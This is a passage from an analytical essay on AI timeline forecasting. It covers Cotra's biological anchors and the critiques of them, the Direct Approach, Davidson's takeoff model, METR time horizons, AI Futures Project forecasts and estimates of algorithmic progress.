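Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach, which he calls "The Trick That Never Works" in the subtitle. He imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988 and eventually with Open Philanthropy, because he thinks they made the same mistake. He argues that computers and brains use computation so differently that the brain's FLOP/s is no better a guide to when AI will arrive than its power consumption of 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains also use energy very differently.

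Yudkowsky's comparison of compute to power consumption goes too far. Scaling laws connect compute to performance, whereas drawing more power does not in itself make a system more capable, so compute is at least the right sort of quantity to look at. But scaling laws do not show that a network becomes transformative at the brain's level of compute, and Yudkowsky has a point there. Cotra's best check was to compare AI systems with animals. On her figures, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing that obviously contradicted this. The test is weak because nobody knows how to score a language model against a mouse.

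Yudkowsky also objects that Cotra's estimate is for a training run that uses methods like those of 2020. If such runs only succeed in the 2050s, researchers have thirty years to find something better, and he expects that they would. A compute requirement that halves every two years cannot represent a switch to a different kind of method, such as the one from balloons to aeroplanes.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make. She calculated when one enormous training run of this sort would become affordable, and never claimed that the first transformative model would come out of such a run. If somebody finds a better method first, transformative AI comes sooner and the calculation still stands. This answers the argument about new methods well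 enough, but it means the 2052 median is no longer a best guess at when transformative AI will arrive, only a date by which one expensive route would probably be open. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and objected that people should not centre a forecast on a number they already know to be too late.

Astral Codex Ten judges that, as of early 2026, no shift had been large enough to invalidate the report's method, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s.

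### How few inputs decide the date

The blogger nostalgebraist had a different objection. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, will continue. If it continues for enough decades, almost any compute requirement becomes affordable. On this view, the forecast depends mostly on a couple of growth rates, even though the anchors take up most of the report.

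By the same rough calculation, if chips stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the largest affordable run in 2050 would be 2 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^32. The lifetime median would still be affordable and the short-horizon median borderline, but the genome and medium-horizon medians would be far too expensive. Freezing algorithms at their 2020 level has almost as large an effect, because the medium-horizon median would still be 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 150 times the largest affordable run. Either change would push the median date well past 2050.

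The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra assumed every 2.5 years. At that slower rate, the price would fall by a factor of about 70 over 25 years instead of about 1,000.

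The anchors affect the forecast less than their share of the report suggests. In the model, prices, budgets and medium-horizon algorithms together improve about 2.6-fold a year around 2030, before any of the caps take effect. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about seven years. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

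The same post defends Cotra on Moore's law, arguing that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out what date follows from them is still useful. But it accepts nostalgebraist's wider point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also singled out algorithmic progress, on which Cotra admitted to having done "very little research" and which turned out to be the least accurate input.

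### A bound or a forecast

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but he values the method because he thinks it limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. Karnofsky calls it very conservative in *Forecasting transformative AI*, since machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection. DeepMind's AlphaStar is good evidence for this, because its training used less compute than the worms in Cotra's estimate use in a single second.

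Yet on Cotra's projections, even this anchor implies transformative AI this century. Its median falls to 10^36 FLOP by 2100, when 1% of the largest economy's GDP would buy about that much compute. Someone who rejects every other anchor as too low but accepts her growth rates should still give transformative AI something like even odds by 2100.

However, the evolution anchor limits the compute needed only if somebody already knows how to run the search. Lin points out in *Biological anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that a computer can search efficiently and that contains one capable of reaching AGI. Evolution had such a set in the genomes that grow into animals. A laboratory with 10^41 FLOP would not produce a mind without knowing what to search through, and it would also need an environment that favors intelligence. Cotra's 90% for the six anchors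 together assumes that researchers have the data and environments they need, and Karnofsky concedes that setting up the trial and error could be prohibitively difficult.

Karnofsky also treated the result as more than a bound. He thought the method was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but his own best guesses in 2021 were close to its output.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. That last change alone could explain much of the shift, because in the rough version of her model the short-horizon median becomes affordable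 about eight years before the medium-horizon one. She also listed reasons for expecting later dates, including regulation and the large investment required.

The new forecast has an odd shape. Its probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year over the next decade. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, these numbers imply just a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2050.

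## Estimates from the performance of AI systems

Cotra considered a simpler method than her anchors, which was to measure how AI systems improve as they get bigger and extend the trend to human level. She dropped the idea because it was unclear which measure of performance to extend. Later forecasters have tried several measures.

### Telling a model's text from a person's

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) measure performance by the error in predicting text, which is L in the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The compute needed to make the work indistinguishable is then an upper bound on the compute needed for competence, since a model could be excellent at a job without sounding like a person. Epoch AI calls this method the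 Direct Approach.

Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E, the error that never goes away, as the unpredictability of human writing, because even a perfect model cannot predict exactly what someone will write next. The other two terms then measure the gap between the model's text and human text.

The size of the gap determines how much text a judge needs. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely every text is to come from the model and from a person. The judge starts at even odds and reads until one answer is 90% likely, or 9 to 1. Each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by an average amount equal to the gap. The judge stops when the logarithm has moved by ln 9, about 2.2, but one time in ten it has moved the wrong way. The average movement is therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76, which gives:

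tokens needed = slowdown × 1.76 ÷ gap

The slowdown is 1 for the ideal judge and higher for real people, who miss most of the clues.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the constants as A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a developer who divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the scaling law reduces to:

gap = 716 × (training compute ÷ 6)^−0.1536

Epoch AI's example of a transformative task is writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens. Its median guess for the slowdown is 53. A model that could get through a whole paper undetected would need:

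gap = 53 × 1.76 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.0167

training compute = 6 × (716 ÷ 0.0167)^6.51 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

This is the compute required with 2022 algorithms. (Hoffmann and colleagues give A as about 406, so 306 may be a misprint, but correcting it only about doubles the answer.) Epoch AI allows for texts much longer than a paper, and the middle of its range, about 21,000 tokens, gives 5 × 10^34 FLOP. These two figures are close to Cotra's medians for the short and medium horizons, although the method uses no information about the brain.

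The agreement means little, because the power of 6.51 magnifies any error in the guessed inputs. A text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute. For a 5,600-token paper, the requirement rises to 5 × 10^35 FLOP if the judge is sharp, with a slowdown of 10, and falls to 10^26 FLOP if the judge is poor, with a slowdown of 290. Epoch AI considers both slowdowns plausible, and its ranges for the slowdown and the text length come from polls of its own staff. If slowdown and text length are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's distribution for covering more than 20.

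Their advantage over Cotra is that experiments could narrow the range. To measure the slowdown, they propose paying volunteers to read text one word at a time and say when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go, where we already know how much compute mastery took.

If a judge who notices everything can't distinguish a model's papers from human ones, it is sound to assume the model is competent, but the calculation uses a judge who needs 53 times as much text as the ideal one. A paper with invented data can read just like a real paper. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, a post explaining the approach, Barnett assumes that the papers are good and not fraudulent, but a judge who only reads them can't establish that. A reader of the post raised a related problem. The scaling law averages over all the training text, so a model's error might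 keep falling because it gets better at predicting web pages unrelated to science.

The extrapolation is also very long. Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, has a gap of about 0.2 by this formula, more than ten times the 0.0167 that the example requires. That required gap is only 1% of E, so a small error in E would invalidate the calculation. The 10^31 FLOP run would also need about 4 × 10^16 training tokens, over a thousand times as many as Qwen3-4B was trained on. If that much useful text doesn't exist, developers couldn't carry out the run, and the figure wouldn't be a practical upper bound.

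Barnett's own central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a "reasonable hard upper bound", and he thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Epoch AI turned the bound into a central estimate by multiplying its distance from 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale by five-sevenths, so a bound of 10^32 gives an estimate of 10^30. Assuming rapid growth in spending and steady algorithmic progress, this gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. An earlier version gave 2036, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* got 2065 by replacing some of that version's inputs with superforecasters' estimates.

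### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured AI performance by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson examined how long it would take AI to go from 20% to 100% on this measure.

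Davidson's best guess for the training requirement, with 2020 algorithms, was 10^36 FLOP to automate all tasks and 10^32 to automate 20% of them. He got the first figure by raising Cotra's distribution by a factor of ten, because automating everything is harder than being transformative, so it isn't really an estimate from AI performance. His own contribution is the four orders of magnitude between the two figures, which he calls the effective FLOP gap.

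Davidson had several weak pieces of evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. Extrapolated benchmark scores suggested that language models would need about four orders of magnitude more compute to solve some tests than others. In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", a brain ten times as large would add about 120. A model ten times as large takes roughly 100 times as much compute to train, which suggests a gap of only two orders of magnitude. But if short-horizon training is enough for the easiest fifth of tasks and the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson thought it could be anywhere from one to eight.

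The gap matters because AI that can do part of the work can help develop AI that does the rest. When AI takes over half of the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half and produce twice as much. Davidson estimated that the gain could be up to eightfold if many copies of the AI work on its half. He applied this to research on chips and algorithms, and to the wider economy that pays for both. In his best-guess scenario, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years without help from AI and about five with it. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was three years.

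A wider gap makes this transition slower but brings full automation closer, if the requirement for full automation stays the same. The first 20% then takes less compute, so the help starts earlier. Davidson compared his dates with those from Cotra's method:

| Requirement for all tasks, 2020 algorithms | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Transformative AI, Cotra's method | All cognitive tasks, Davidson's model |
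|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold, and widening the gap with it, delays full automation by only 12 years.

Part of the effect of a wider gap arises because the code of Davidson's model uses the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks to set those for 5% and 10% as well. If someone raises the requirement for 100% from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and keeps the one for 20% at 10^32, the requirement for 5% falls more than tenfold, from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29. There is no good reason why the easiest tasks should need less compute because the hardest need more. Investors in the model "wake up" and spend far more once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the change brings the investment boom forward by about two and a half years.

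The claim that a slower transition means earlier full automation also depends on Davidson changing the gap in his model while holding everything else fixed. Outside the model, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate, such as a shortage of training data, might also discourage investors and slow down research, so the claim may not hold.

Above all, the framework starts, like Cotra's, from an estimate of the compute needed using the ideas of 2020, so Yudkowsky's objection about better methods applies to it too. Davidson acknowledges that he leaves out the discovery of new paradigms. He also leaves out data and training environments. He gives about a 6% chance that AI will jump ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress somewhere around the human range. Later forecasters have rerun the model with measured growth rates and gotten considerably earlier dates.

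### Task time horizons

The research group METR has measured how long a task AI can complete, though nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks AI could do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve for how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The AI's task time horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

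The horizon should depend on training compute for a simple reason. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model, which it attributes to Sinha and colleagues, in which a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI with a 1% chance of error at each step has even odds of completing 69 steps. With a 0.1% chance of error, it has even odds of completing 693. The error rate tends to fall as a power of compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of compute.

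Whitfill and colleagues reached a similar formula from historical trends. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. If compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, these trends imply that the horizon is proportional to a fixed power of effective compute. They checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms within each family. A single power of about 0.45 fitted well over four orders of magnitude of compute, although the curve flattened somewhat at the top and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

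With that exponent, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. Going from five hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2,300 times as much, and going from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 500,000 times as much. These are multiples of the compute used for the five-hour model, which developers rarely publish.

Whitfill and colleagues use the formula to estimate how much slower compute growth would delay longer horizons. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If it does, the formula predicts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend does. They give no FLOP figure for human-level AI because they don't say what horizon would count as human level.

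These estimates depend on the relationship between training compute and the time horizon staying constant, and there are signs that it has not. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If a new kind of training can raise the horizon this quickly while using a small part of the compute budget, total compute is a poor guide to the horizon during that time.

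The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, according to METR, and the latest models fail relatively few of them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to working weeks, months and years, but follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, so even a one-year horizon would not show that an AI could do every kind of mental work.

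### Forecasts without a FLOP figure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same trend in place of Cotra's anchors. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when an "Automated Coder" could replace all of an AI company's programmers. The forecasters choose the horizon such a system would need, convert the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, and extend it to that horizon. This gives the compute requirement as a multiple of the effective compute of today's models.

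The choice of horizon is mostly a judgement call. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the horizon he required from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, that change alone reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 11.

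An even bigger problem is whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the forecasters expect the trend to curve upwards at some point. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the parameter for this curve could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considers the horizon too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier, and left horizons out of his own model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

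Kwa's model goes directly from effective compute to f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ compute at which AI can do half)

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. With middle values, reaching 99% takes about 2 million times the effective compute of January 2026. The extreme values give multiples from 1,000 to 20 billion. The requirement is therefore uncertain by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though the target is much narrower than human-level AI and the estimate starts from today's systems. The date is less uncertain, because effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year in Kwa's model.

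By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had also stopped relying on the horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The present uplift is disputed. A METR study found at most 1.2, which may be too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part, and Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from those figures instead gives 33 and 13 months, a much narrower range than any forecast based on a compute requirement has produced.

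The group found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

AI Futures Project's website now shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of effective compute. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the change. First, effective compute has no meaning without some measure of capability, because comparing the efficiency of two algorithms requires knowing when their results are equally good. Second, the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model still includes compute, and every tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points to the index. But it outputs a date and a score, so anyone who wants a requirement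 in FLOP has to supply the training compute of a current model and assume that the same relationship holds at larger scales.

The index has the same problem that deterred Cotra, since a model can score well on benchmarks without being able to do the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on tasks from its staff's jobs. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

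## How fast better algorithms lower the requirement

Cotra and Davidson estimated compute requirements for the algorithms of 2020, and Barnett and Besiroglu for those of 2022. To turn such a figure into one for a later year, a forecaster has to know how much more efficient training has become in the meantime. If R(k, t) is again the compute requirement for capability k at date t, and t₀ is the reference year, then:

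efficiency gain = R(k, t₀) ÷ R(k, t)

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A training run is large enough for k when its effective compute reaches R(k, t₀). If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, it falls by a factor of g^n over n years, so small differences in g eventually produce large differences in the requirement. The table below starts from a requirement of 10^30 FLOP. Its last column is for a developer whose largest run is 10^26 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year, the average growth over the past decade according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

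| Yearly fall in the requirement | Requirement after 5 years | Years until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Years if the largest run grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 35 | 5.6 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The choice between these rates moves the date by less than three years for a developer who keeps buying chips, but by thirty years for one limited to 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who expects human-level AI to come from a small cluster is therefore relying almost entirely on better algorithms.

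### What researchers have measured

The simplest method is to pick a fixed level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in their 2020 study of AlexNet, which Cotra relied on. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

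The method gets very noisy with recent language models because only a few of them perform at any given level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this pair, taken at face value, implies that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a single formula, a scaling law in which efficiency improves steadily over time, to about 230 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halves roughly every eight months, a reduction of nearly threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the decade or so they studied. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also wrongly assumes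 that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the formula cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

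A second attempt deals with part of this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + b

Here s is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated s from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of several sizes that share a recipe, so differences within it come from compute alone. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

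yearly fall in the requirement = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on s. The first two Llama generations give estimates of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third, Llama 3.1, gives twentyfold. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also assumed that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, because they had too little data to test this.

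Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of that period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. But even after adjusting for release date, a single company's models could differ 41-fold in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles. That equals about three years of shared progress, so the choice of which models to compare can easily affect an estimate more than the trend does.

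They also concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of the best models' performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the top model of their first period and the top model of their last. But the top model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, a fairly small open model released after GPT-4, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly the largest training runs grew, and probably compute's contribution to performance too.

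Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. The estimate he relies on most is for the compute needed to run models, not to train them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used threefold in their calculations and warned that nobody outside the AI companies has good figures for the training compute of models since 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

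Ho's own best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between twofold and fiftyfold. It is higher partly because it includes gains from post-training, the stage after text prediction in which developers use reinforcement learning and similar methods. Most of the studies miss nearly all of these gains. Ho is still uneasy about the number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, do not look that different in design, but at tenfold a year the second should be about a million times as efficient as the first.

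### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the factor of 22,000 by rebuilding it one piece at a time. They started with the LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its successor, the transformer, compares each token directly with the others in view. GPT-3 and nearly all later language models are transformers.

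The researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older or simpler ones. They changed the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), the way the network keeps track of word order, the rescaling of signals between layers, the schedule for the size of each training step, and the optimizer that adjusts the parameters. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, but the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 still to be explained.

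The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^−a for the old algorithm and as C^−b for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. Setting the two errors equal gives:

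efficiency gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the gain grows by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 10 over five orders of magnitude. An improvement whose gain grows with compute is scale-dependent. Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested were not scale-dependent. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same slope as a modern one.

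They calculated that one other improvement also depends on scale, namely the better balance of parameters and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. A poor balance like GPT-3's wastes a small share of the compute in a small run and a larger share in a larger one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023:

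352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (parameters and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their unrounded total is a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to Moore's law over ten years. They attribute 72% of the total gain to the transformer, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth to it.

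The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and over that distance a small error in the slopes matters a lot. In the example above, if b were 30% larger than a instead of 20%, the gain over five orders of magnitude would be 32-fold instead of tenfold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than this extrapolation implies. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the general finding is fairly robust, though the figure of 352 is not.

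A group at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar view using a different method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5: LayerNorm (a way of rescaling signals between layers), rotary position encoding (a way of marking word order) and FlashAttention (a way of computing attention that moves less data through memory). Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, saved no training compute at this size. Josephson compares these results with published estimates that the transformer cuts compute 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and guesses that changes whose benefit depends on scale account for about 99% of the cumulative gains.

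The XLab tests are weaker evidence than the LSTM comparison. They used only one model size, so the group had to rely on earlier papers to decide which improvements were scale-dependent. And FlashAttention mainly saves time rather than arithmetic, so the saving in FLOP may be less than 3.5-fold.

### How the comparison affects the rate

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method gives tenfold algorithmic progress, although no algorithm has improved since the switch. In a similar case from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts transformers that grow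 with the compute budgets of the time become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer of the same date, they stay exactly twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero.

This matters for anyone who wants to know how quickly algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the published rates are too high for that purpose, but thinks the figures AI companies use internally are probably not far off. To explain why, he imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company can measure its progress by asking how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 3.3-fold. Or it can train a smaller model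 with the 2026 algorithms on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP and ask the same question about that model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The second figure is the right one when compute is fixed. The two figures are close because compute only tripled between the comparisons, whereas a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012 includes a rise in compute of many orders of magnitude. Davidson guesses that companies compare new algorithms with their own recent ones every few months, and that the bias is therefore small.

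This seems right, but Davidson has no company data and asks the companies to publish some. A small yearly bias also compounds. With his numbers, five years at 3.3-fold give about four times as much progress as five years at 2.5-fold. And his argument is about companies that already train at 10^25 FLOP. In another of his made-up examples, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. A researcher with 10^20 FLOP would therefore get only the smaller saving, however the companies measure their progress.

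### Better data and distillation

Epoch AI suspects that most of this progress comes from better data, drawing on an argument by Millidge (2025) in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains useful pages picked by a trained filter from a much larger part of the web.

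On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2025 recipe on the 2025 data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The shortfall suggests that the gains overlap more than this, or that the measurements are noisy.

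The balance could be different in large runs. A small model can't hold much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model has room for mediocre text, and training it takes so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was making very large runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot detect.

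Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, produces some of the largest savings. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but distillation required training BERT first, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

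Distillation may also explain why small models have improved so quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. When they included smaller developers, it fell 8,000-fold. In their analysis, Microsoft's models were 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. Microsoft's Phi models learn largely from text that other AI systems wrote, so some of this advantage probably comes from those systems.

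Byrnes tries to separate the causes for one case. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. By early 2026 a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes guesses that it breaks down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) = 600

Excluding hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Learning algorithms alone give less than 1.3-fold a year. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, not counting the transformer itself and the correction to the balance of parameters and text. The split is a rough guess, and Byrnes has no experience training language models, but it agrees reasonably well with the experiments.

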